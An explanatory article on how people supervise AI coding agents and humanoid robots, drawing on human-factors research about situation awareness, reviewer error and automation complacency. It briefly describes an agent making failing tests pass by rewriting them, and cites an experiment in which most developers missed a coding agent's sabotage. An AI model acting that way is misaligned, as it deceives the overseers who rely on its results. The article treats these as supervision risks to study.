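# How people keep track of AI agents and humanoid robots that replace human operators

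## From operating machines to supervising them

Supervising AI agents and humanoid robots means following what they do, and stepping in when something goes wrong, once they have taken over tasks that people used to do by hand. Pilots, power station crews and factory operators have supervised automatic equipment for decades, and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with technology) developed much of the vocabulary for describing this work by studying them.

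Suppose a developer at an online shop asks one coding agent to fix a bug in the checkout page, another to add gift cards, and a third to check the existing payment code for faults. Kumari (2026), in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*, gives much the same split as an example of how developers now use agents. Later, the developer needs to know which agents are still running and which are waiting for an answer. She also needs to know which files each has changed, whether the bug fix and the gift card work affect the same file, and whether any agent can reach the live customer database.

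A warehouse worker might spend a year steering a humanoid robot from a desk, with sensors on his hands and arms, to lift bins from a shelf onto a conveyor. Then software takes over, and he watches the robot on a screen. At any moment he needs to know whether the software or his own controls are driving the robot, whether it has a firm hold on the bin, who is standing near it, and what its arms will do if he takes over halfway through the lift. This example is slightly ahead of current practice. The Los Angeles Times described "pilots" at the San Francisco startup Encord who steer robot arms for hours to record training data. Encord's co-founder, Ulrik Hansen, expects that robots at work will still need people to take control occasionally when they make mistakes.

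### Machines, modes and supervisors

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or running commands, with little or no human input between steps. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on scoring agents by inspecting their code, uses a looser definition that covers AI systems that can achieve complex goals autonomously. The narrower definition is useful for supervision because it identifies when a person can lose track of the agent, which is between steps.

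A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan and often must keep moving its joints to stay upright, so pausing it can make it fall, whereas a paused software agent just waits. *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots* (Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova, 2013) describes human walking as something like a controlled fall, in which a person would topple if a leg froze in mid-swing. A robot that walks this way would topple too. Agents also already produce work faster than anyone can read it, while humanoids in 2026 were near human speed on some tasks and slower on others.

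Teleoperation is direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance. In his classic definition, the engineer Thomas Sheridan stressed that this control is "direct and continuous", so the robot responds to the person in real time, apart from any delay in the connection. The National Research Council's *Virtual Reality* (1995) uses "telerobot" for any robot that a person controls from a distance, however much it does by itself, and credits Sheridan with distinguishing machines that a person moves continuously from those with partial autonomy. Sheridan (2016), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, traces how robots have become more autonomous, from arms that copied an operator's movements to handle nuclear waste to machines that use artificial intelligence under human supervision.

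A mode is the state that determines who controls a machine and how it will respond. In the warehouse, moving a hand sensor does nothing while the robot is in autonomous mode, but swings a loaded arm when the robot is being driven remotely. Software also has modes, and they can change without the user asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which an automatic check, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. A developer who has stopped expecting questions may then come back to find that the agent has been waiting for her answer.

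The supervisor is the person expected to follow a machine's work and step in when needed. Goodrich and colleagues observe that with added autonomy, the operator no longer has to command every joint but becomes a manager or supervisor, which brings its own difficulties.

### The supervisor's cycle

Sheridan calls this arrangement supervisory control. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) defines it as a person interpreting what is happening with a computer's help, and setting subgoals that a computer then works towards automatically. Sheridan drew it as two loops. In the inner loop, a computer close to the task senses, acts and corrects by itself. In the outer loop, a person exchanges commands and reports with a second computer, often far from the task and sometimes over a slow connection. He suggested thinking of the task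 computers as "closely-watched and frequently reprogrammed robots", which still fits both opening cases rather well.

The outer loop is a cycle in which the supervisor plans the work, instructs the machine, watches it, intervenes if necessary, and learns something to use in the next plan. Sheridan counted a sixth activity, discovering that the machine has failed or finished, and Sheridan's short essay *Automation* also lists diagnosing problems separately. In practice, diagnosis is the hard part of watching. For the developer, planning means deciding that the bug and the gift cards can go ahead at the same time, and instructing means writing the three requests. Watching means checking progress and noticing that one agent has misread its task. She intervenes by stopping that agent or rewording the request, and she might learn that this agent needs the name of the right test file. The warehouse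 worker's cycle has the same parts, but intervening may mean taking hold of a moving robot that is carrying a load.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, using an AI model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute them to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. A typical session had about four exchanges, and the agent took around ten actions after each request. The figures cover only interactive sessions. Including agents that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic says make up a substantial share of activity, would presumably shift more of the decisions to agents.

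### Situation awareness

The supervisor needs situation awareness at each point in the cycle. This involves noticing what matters in a situation, understanding what it means and predicting what comes next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley defined these three levels in 1988, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI, builds on her definition.

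Perception is the lowest level. The developer sees on her screen that two agents are running, the one assigned to the bug has finished, and its tests have passed. The warehouse worker sees that the robot is in autonomous mode and has stopped with both hands on a bin.

Comprehension is working out what those facts mean for the job. The developer realises that the tests passed because the agent rewrote the one that used to fail, so the bug may still be there. The worker realises that the bin is heavier than usual and that the robot's grip is slipping.

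Projection is foreseeing what will happen next. The developer foresees that the gift-card agent's changes, which are based on the old checkout code, will conflict with the bug fix when she combines the two. The worker foresees that the robot will step back to steady itself, into an aisle where a colleague is walking.

A person can do well at one level and fail at the next. The developer who reads "tests passed" has perceived the screen correctly, but she will ship the bug if she stops there.

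There is decent evidence that situation awareness matters for performance. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in fields including military operations and aviation, in which situation awareness predicted how well people performed. Critics have objected that the analysis selected for positive, statistically significant results. If they are right, it shows that situation awareness can predict performance, but not how often it does.

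Situation awareness is a person's picture of the present moment, while a mental model is a longer-lasting idea of how a system behaves and where it fails. For example, a worker whose mental model includes the fact that a robot struggles with heavy bins can correctly interpret a sudden stop. The National Academies note that who does which part of a job used to be fairly fixed, so people could learn it once. Where tasks pass back and forth between person and machine, this knowledge has become part of situation awareness, and the supervisor has to keep it up to date.

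The opening cases also show that awareness of the task is separate from awareness of the machine. The developer may know the shop's checkout code thoroughly but not know that an agent is working from an outdated copy of it. The warehouse worker may see the shelf and bin clearly on camera but not know how hard the robot is gripping. Goodrich and colleagues note that the robot itself may lack the sensors to measure such things. According to the National Academies, a supervisor may need to know, among other things, an AI system's status and goals, the validity of its data, its confidence, its ability to do the job and its projected actions.

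People who did the work themselves knew much of what was happening without having to check. A programmer who typed a change knew what she meant by it, and a worker whose own hands moved the robot's arms knew where they were going next. When an AI agent or robot takes over, the supervisor has to get that knowledge from a screen or by watching the machine. People who lose it over time are out of the loop, meaning they no longer know enough about the automated task to step in well.

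AI agents may be harder to supervise than older automation. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual theory assumes a partner whose behaviour is bounded and fairly stable, so that a person who keeps comparing expectations with events will get closer to the truth. It names three ways agents break that assumption. An agent can change its plan during a run, which undermines the supervisor's projection of what it will do next. Its fluent explanations can hide weak evidence, which undermines comprehension. And an update to the model, its instructions or its memory can change how the "same" agent behaves, so that the supervisor's mental model goes out of date without their noticing. The paper is a commentary and reports no experiment, so it gives reasons to expect these problems but does not measure them. The last problem also applies to any humanoid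 whose maker updates its control software.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

How much awareness a supervisor needs, and when, depends on where the person stands in the flow of work.

A supervisor who approves each action sees it before it happens. A software developer's agent, for example, requests permission before running a command, and a robot might propose a grasp and wait for a worker to confirm it. The supervisor must understand each step well enough to judge it, and the machine can work no faster than the supervisor responds.

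A supervisor who watches lets the machine run but can interrupt it. This role places the greatest demand on projection, since an interruption helps only if it comes in time. Engineers often describe such a person as "on the loop", but the National Academies use that phrase for a weaker form of control than it suggests. In operations too fast or too large for manual control, they don't expect anyone to catch an error before it occurs. The person may only be able to switch the automation off or change how it behaves from then on.

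Some supervisors review work only after it is finished. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight and has their proposed code changes ready for people to review by morning. Reviewing afterwards suits work that people can undo, which includes much software work, although nobody can make a leaked password secret again. It suits less of what humanoid robots do. A manager can study the day's video to improve the next day's lifting, but can't undo the injury if a robot drops a bin on someone's foot.

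One person may hold all three roles in an afternoon, approving the agent's plan, watching the riskier steps and reviewing the rest. Supervisors only partly control which role they take. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate decision by its developer, separate from how capable the agent is. Anthropic made such a decision for Claude Code. From August 14, 2026, new sessions on its individual and team plans ran in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set something else, so users who kept the default went from approving actions to watching them. Anthropic still recommended that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. Many users had already chosen to approve less. The Decoder, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, wrote that new users let the agent proceed without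 any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people gave it more autonomy as they gained experience.

### The handover by late 2026

Handing work to AI agents had become ordinary in software by the autumn of 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reports an announcement by OpenAI's product head that the company's coding agent, Codex, passed 20 million weekly users in August. Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user. The best measure of the work itself comes from the annual report of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where developers store and combine code. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) summarises the report, which covers pull requests, the proposed changes that a project must accept before they take effect. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, about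 110 million that month. People may have rewritten many of those drafts, so the figures don't measure how often agents finish the work unaided.

Humanoid robots were spreading quickly from a tiny base. The research firm Omdia put 2025 shipments at just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026). Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research (2026) put worldwide shipments at more than 22,000, while the market analysts IDC put them at nearly 25,000, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). The estimates may differ partly because each source defines "humanoid" differently, since some models roll on wheels. Counterpoint's count for the first nine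 months passed 38,000, as Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reported in December.

Most of these robots had not taken over anyone's factory job. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data, and about 19% to service and guidance. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together roughly 4,000 machines worldwide. Some of the other robots created work for operators. The Los Angeles Times reported that China has more than 40 state-owned centres where people teach robots how to move. Counterpoint's analysts said in Vedomosti in December that most projects in factories, warehouses and logistics were still trials, and that they expected clearer growth there in the first half of 2027. Shanghai aims to have 8,000 humanoids on active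 production lines by 2028.

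## How far machines outpace human checking

A machine can produce more work than its supervisor has time to check. Even with unlimited time, a supervisor can do harm if the machine errs so rarely that the supervisor makes more mistakes than they catch. Slowing the machine down would give the supervisor more time to check its work, but it wouldn't make their judgement more accurate.

### Reading an agent's output

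The best measurements of speed come from coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and Codex, covering about 4,300 sessions between September 2025 and June 2026. At the median step, Claude Code produced 46.8 tokens (word fragments) a second and Codex produced 33.9. These speeds include the short wait before a model starts to answer.

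*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a study of developers who run several agents at once, compared those speeds with a reading speed of about 5.3 tokens a second. That is equivalent to 238 words a minute, since a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) used 190 studies with 18,573 participants to estimate this average for adults silently reading English non-fiction. By this measure, agents write six to nine times as fast as people read.

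An AI agent that generates 40 tokens a second produces 144,000 tokens in an hour, or about 108,000 words. An average reader would need about 7.5 hours to read them. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of research on reading, gives a normal range of 200 to 400 words a minute for educated adults. Even at 400 words a minute, the reading would take 4.5 hours. The review found little evidence that speed readers can go fast and still understand the text well.

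An ordinary hour of an agent's work produces less text than this, because agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, such as a test suite that takes minutes to run. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues studied, models were generating output for 41% of the time that agents spent on requests. At that rate, an hour of work would yield about 59,000 tokens, or three hours' reading. The supervisor can't read all of it, because the logs of both products encrypt the model's reasoning. Reasoning made up about 41% of Codex's output, and leaving out the same share here would cut the reading to a little under two hours.

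An agent's output is only part of its trace, the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and results. A typical step in the logs added 875 tokens of new input, such as the contents of a file, to the 214 tokens that the agent wrote. A supervisor needs some of that input to tell whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it. Code also takes longer to read than prose. Long and colleagues quote a blogger's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. Many developers also have more than one agent to follow. Among the 14 experienced developers Long and colleagues interviewed, the most common number was three at once.

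I would be surprising if people read it all, and the logs suggest that they don't.

The median gap before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, enough time to read about 330 words. For the median request, the agent spent 29 seconds generating text, or roughly 860 words at 40 tokens a second, including hidden reasoning. Some users presumably read while the agent works, and a small request may need only a quick look at the result.

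### Longer tasks between checks

Agents are also taking on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

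One request can bring back work that would take a person 27 hours, or more than three working days, and a supervisor has to check it knowing there is an even chance that the agent has failed. The agent itself may finish much sooner than a person would. Most requests are still far smaller. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, half took less than 38 seconds and only 1% took more than 44 minutes.

The time-horizon estimates are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

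Figures from real work are lower but show the same trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. Using company data, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field could be up to ten times as fast. Naam also thinks that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the benchmark trend. Even so, supervisors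 at OpenAI are receiving longer pieces of finished work than they were in the spring.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer with plenty of time checks every action and catches 8 of the 10 errors, but also wrongly flags 2% of the correct actions, or about 200. Only 8 of the roughly 208 flags, about 4%, are right.

Now suppose every flag overrides the agent, and overriding a correct action produces a wrong one. The reviewer eliminates 8 of the original 10 errors but adds about 200, so the total rises to about 202.

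This reviewer is not careless, and judges about 98% of the actions correctly. The trouble is that correct actions outnumber errors by 999 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags swamps the errors caught. The same person would have been a great help with a worse agent:

| Agent's errors in 10,000 actions | Errors caught | Correct actions flagged | Share of flags that are right | Errors after review |
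|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 800 | 180 | 82% | 380 |
| 250 | 200 | 195 | 51% | 245 |
| 100 | 80 | 198 | 29% | 218 |
| 10 | 8 | 200 | 4% | 202 |

More generally, let *p* be the share of actions that the agent gets wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly flags. Review with automatic override reduces errors only if *p* × *s* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *f*. The reviewer above breaks even when the agent gets about 2.4% of its actions wrong. To improve on the agent with 10 errors, the reviewer would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,250 correct actions.

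Automatic override is the harshest way to use a flag. If each flag instead went to an equally good, independent second reviewer, that person would on average confirm 6.4 of the 8 correct flags and about 4 of the 200 false flags. Between seven and eight errors would remain, slightly fewer than 10, and the process would take more than 10,000 checks. This estimate also assumes that the second reviewer keeps taking flags seriously when 24 out of 25 are false, which is doubtful because of alert fatigue.

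A catch rate of 8 errors in 10 may be optimistic too. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Sabotage is meant to escape notice, though, so people probably catch more of an agent's ordinary mistakes.

### Where human checking still helps

The invented agent gets 99.9% of single actions right, but small error rates add up over a long task. If its errors were independent and it never corrected them, it would have about a 50% chance of making at least one error over 700 actions. Agents often notice and fix their own mistakes, so real results follow this calculation only loosely.

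Whole tasks fail much more often than one time in a thousand. OpenAI's 46% success rate means agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. If half of all finished tasks are wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, about 98% of the reviewer's flags will be correct, which makes this level of accuracy very useful for checking whole tasks even though it does harm when checking single actions.

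A reviewer also helps more if their errors differ from the machine's. A developer who checks an agent's code for an online shop by relying on tests the agent wrote will tend to miss whatever the agent overlooked. If she opens the checkout page and tries to pay with a gift card, she may find a fault that neither the code nor the tests reveal. A second AI model used as a checker may miss the same errors as the first if the two learned from similar data.

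Sometimes the person has information the machine lacks. The developer may remember that the shop promised one customer an old discount, and the warehouse worker may know that the floor by the loading door is wet. An agent's usual accuracy is a poor guide in these cases because it reflects situations where the agent had the information it needed. The supervisor can concentrate on these exceptions and leave the rest alone.

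Differences in damage can also justify a check that adds errors overall. In the example, the reviewer removes 8 errors and introduces 200, so the review is worthwhile if an average error by the agent does more than 25 times as much damage as a wrongful override. If an override only delays a harmless command by a few minutes, review is clearly worthwhile for commands that could delete the customer database, but not for ones that correct a typing mistake in a comment.

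### Humanoids on the job

Humanoids aren't yet faster than people at most physical work, though they have come close at one simple task. In May 2026 the robot maker Figure AI livestreamed a ten-hour contest between its F.03 humanoid and an intern named Aime. Each had to find the barcode on a package, pick the package up and place it barcode down on a conveyor belt (ProPakistani, 2026). Aime sorted 12,924 packages and the robot 12,732, according to scores posted by Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock (quoted in ForkLog, 2026). That is 2.79 seconds a package for Aime and 2.83 for the robot.

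The averages cover the full ten hours, including Aime's breaks, so he must have been somewhat faster while sorting. The robot reportedly took the lead around the fifth hour, when he went to the bathroom, and he later regained it. His left forearm was sore afterwards.

In another, much longer demonstration, Figure's robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in 24 hours, or about one every 3.1 seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. Adcock said they ran "without failure", which could mean only that no robot broke down. Neither this claim nor the contest scores give the share of packages that ended up with the barcode facing the right way, so they are better evidence of speed and endurance than of accuracy.

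Other factory work has gone more slowly. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a Figure humanoid on trial moves components from containers into trolleys, and also has to walk and pull the trolley. BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, said in August 2026 that the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He didn't say by how much. The contest robot stood at a conveyor and repeated one short routine, which probably explains much of the difference.

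At these speeds a person can follow a single humanoid. An hour of package sorting takes an hour to watch, whereas an hour of a coding agent's output can take several hours to read. But giving every robot a full-time watcher would save no labour, and even a low rate of false flags would cause frequent stops for robots too. A supervisor who wrongly stopped the contest robot on 2% of packages would have halted it about 255 times in ten hours, or once every two and a half minutes.

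Single movements can be much faster than the task they belong to. In April 2026 a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, an average of about seven metres a second. Fortune reported that this was faster than the human world record. If a supervisor took one second to notice a problem and press stop, the robot would travel about seven metres before it began to slow down. Reaction time also limits what a person can prevent when taking over a warehouse robot, even though these robots don't sprint. For example, a package that slips from a robot's hands a metre above the floor lands in less than half a second.

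## Why supervisors lose track of reliable machines

Even a supervisor with plenty of time may not know what a machine is doing when it fails. Most of the reasons for this get stronger as the machine gets better.

### Failing vigilance and complacency

People find it very hard to keep watching for something that almost never happens. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined how automation changes the work of people who run process plants and aircraft. She concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, that even a highly motivated person can effectively watch a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it.

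A warehouse worker may watch a humanoid robot lift bins for a whole shift. After an hour without a dropped bin, he may still be looking at the screen, but he could easily miss the slight tilt that comes before a fall. Bainbridge proposed leaving rare faults to automatic alarms, but then asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help, since people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

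Complacency means checking a machine less because it has been right so often. Complacent people have turned to something else, unlike people whose vigilance fails while they are still trying to watch. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, describes people who stop looking at the process that the automation controls, and so don't notice when it fails. People with a related problem, automation bias, do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind the recommendation.

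Checking less is often sensible. If a coding agent has got its last 200 small changes right, a developer who rereads every line spends time that riskier work may need. But she learns little about rare failures from this experience. Suppose the agent makes a serious error in one in 1,000 tasks and she gives it 20 tasks a day. After 25 working days, there is about a 61% chance that she has never seen such an error. Wickens calls a failure like this a "black swan", a rare event that users don't expect to happen, at least not to them.

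### Passive processing, poor feedback and outdated mental models

People who make a decision themselves have to work out what the facts mean, and they tend to remember what they work out. Reading about a decision a machine has already made takes less thought. For example, a developer who fixes a checkout bug in an online shop has to find out why payments fail, and in doing so she learns which other parts of the shop use the same code. If an agent fixes the bug and she reads its summary, she may remember only that the bug was fixed.

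Bainbridge argued that operators who control a process by hand keep in mind the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. Some operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a supervisor who has to take over from a failing machine has no time to do this.

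Automation also removes feedback. A person lifting a bin feels its weight at once, but a supervisor watching a humanoid may see the same smooth movement whether the bin is light or nearly too heavy. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can also hide a developing problem by compensating for it until it is too large to control. A humanoid that keeps shifting its weight to make up for a worn ankle joint might look steady until it falls. A coding agent might retry a failed connection until it works, and the developer would never learn that the connection is unreliable. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than get worse gradually.

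A wrong mental model leads a supervisor to misread even good feedback. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI makes good mental models harder to form than older automation did. Systems that learn from data have no set of rules for a user to read, so people form their own ideas of what the system can do, and these are often wrong. The system may then change without their noticing, as Lou and colleagues also warned about AI agents. A worker who has learned that a robot stops when a bin is too heavy may still expect it to stop after an update makes it try a second grip instead.

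### Loss of practised skill

Physical skills fade without use, and Bainbridge thought that the finer points of timing and of how strongly to respond suffer most. Experienced plant operators move a process's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced operators repeatedly overshoot and correct. After a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator then has trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

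Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. New staff may never acquire it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Software teams may face the same problem. Many people who now review agents' code learned to program by writing code themselves, and their successors may have done much less of it.

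### Out of the loop

These causes can combine in one incident. Suppose the robot has lifted bins without a fault for six weeks. The worker now does paperwork and glances up every few minutes, but he took in very little the last few times. He doesn't know that the shelves hold heavier stock this week, because he no longer lifts or steers anything. The robot has been tightening its grip to compensate, and the camera shows nothing odd. When a bin starts to slip, he waits for the robot to stop, as it used to before the update. It doesn't, so he takes control, but he is out of practice and swings the load towards the aisle.

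Most of these lapses are small, and some would have looked reasonable that morning. Together they put him out of the loop.

Researchers define the problem slightly differently. Wickens includes failing to notice and failing to understand, while *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* also includes the loss of manual skill. The difference matters for remedies because a good display might restore a person's awareness in minutes but can't restore a lost skill.

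Bainbridge described the situation as a set of ironies, meaning outcomes directly opposite to what people would expect:

- Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them, but the designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems.
- A designer who tries to remove the operator still leaves that person with whatever tasks the designer can't work out how to automate.
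- Operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload. Automation has meanwhile taken away their practice.
- A company installs automation because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly.
- The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

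Endsley drew on about 30 years of later research to describe what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely the people overseeing it are to know critical information and be able to take manual control when needed. By "more automation" she means automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, operates at a higher level or carries out longer sequences of tasks. AI agents and humanoids have been advancing in all of these ways.

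A more reliable machine can be safer overall even when its supervisor becomes much worse at correcting failures. Suppose a machine fails once in 100 tasks and its supervisor corrects 80% of the failures, which leaves two uncorrected failures in every 1,000 tasks. A better machine fails once in 1,000 tasks, but its supervisor has lost track of its work and corrects only 20% of the failures. That leaves 0.8 uncorrected failures per 1,000 tasks, a fall of 60%. The conundrum matters most when a company relies on the supervisor to catch the remaining failures, especially if those failures do more damage than the old ones.

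### Evidence from experiments

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the idea in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students made choices in a navigation task with an expert system, a program that follows rules to recommend a decision. Their control ranged from making every choice unaided to watching the system choose. The system then failed, and the students had to carry on without it.

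Participants with less control had poorer situation awareness, and lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. Keeping people more involved reduced the loss of awareness. Participants noticed the basic facts but understood them less well, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was passive processing rather than a failure to watch. A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade much, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of lost practice.

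In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A low degree of automation might only gather or analyse information, while a high degree chooses an action and carries it out. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely each outcome followed the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

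| Outcome as automation increased | Studies | Average rank correlation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation helped while it worked but hurt when it failed. Wickens, who took part in the analysis, calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The correlations measure how consistently an outcome changed with automation, not how much it changed. Awareness fell in five studies, stayed the same in four and rose in two. One of the two studies where it rose, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), tested 30 people.

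The harm seemed greatest when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In six studies of such automation, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of the six supplied data on breakdowns. If the finding holds, it is a concern for supervisors of AI agents and humanoids, which routinely choose and carry out actions.

The main criticism is that most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone else, and that those four showed little sign of the pattern. In their own later experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed nuclear power crews worked through realistic procedures in a full simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees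 of automation. The crews' awareness rose as automation increased, and their handling of failures got no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They pointed out that in the simulator, a plant valve failed while the automated procedure system kept working. That scenario tests whether automation helps people deal with a fault elsewhere, which it may well do, but not what happens when the automation itself breaks down. They also objected that the awareness measure partly captured general knowledge of the plant, and that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a real difference.

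Their reply also relied on the crews' own ratings, which suggested that people felt more out of the loop with more automation. Self-ratings are weak evidence, for reasons given below. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators, and they consider it an open question whether its findings apply to complex workplaces.

The evidence is therefore reasonably good for students doing unfamiliar tasks, and thin for experts. Experts might keep track better because they know the process well enough to interpret a few clues, or worse because they supervise for years rather than an afternoon. Nuclear crews are probably more like senior developers than students are, but a procedure system is far more predictable than an AI agent.

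### Measuring awareness

The dispute over the nuclear crews shows that whether awareness rises or falls can depend on how researchers measure it. Two established methods are the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) and SART, a self-rating scale. Salmon and colleagues noted that researchers had used both extensively, but saw no valid and reliable method for measuring awareness in military command and control.

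In SAGAT, the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions. The developer might have to name the file her gift-card agent last changed, explain why the tests passed, and predict whether the two agents' changes will conflict. The experimenter then compares her answers with the actual state of the task.

This method can test perception, comprehension and projection separately, and people can't look up the answers. It has more supporting evidence than rival methods. However, it interrupts the work and depends partly on memory, so a developer gets no credit for knowing exactly where to find a fact on her screen. It also suits software better than robots, because pausing a humanoid can make it fall. Tests of robot supervision therefore usually need a simulator or a recording.

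**Asking during the task.** The experimenter can instead ask questions while the work continues and the displays stay visible. A quick, correct answer suggests that the supervisor already knew the answer or knew where to look. The task doesn't have to be frozen, so this method could work with a real robot. But a slow answer may only mean that the supervisor was busy, and a question can create the awareness it is supposed to measure, as when a worker hears "Is anyone behind the robot?" and looks.

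Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy, and they can answer after a real shift without being interrupted. But people don't know what they missed. Endsley reports that in a meta-analysis of 37 studies, people's ratings of their awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures of it. She suggests several reasons, including a lack of feedback. A driver who overlooks a cyclist, for example, never finds out if nothing goes wrong.

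Endsley also cites a study of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's Autopilot system improved their situation awareness, although 45% reported more complacency and 21% reported relying on the system too much. These answers could all be accurate. Endsley suggests that drivers sometimes see more because they have time to look around, and sometimes see less because their minds wander. The danger is that they can't tell which is happening. Self-ratings are still useful as a measure of confidence, because a supervisor who wrongly feels well informed has no reason to look again.

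An organisation can plant known errors in real work and count how many the supervisor catches. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. For a developer, the planted error might be a bug in an agent's proposed change, which the system removes if the developer approves the change. For the warehouse worker, it would have to be a recorded or simulated fault on the screen, because nobody should loosen a real robot's grip as a test.

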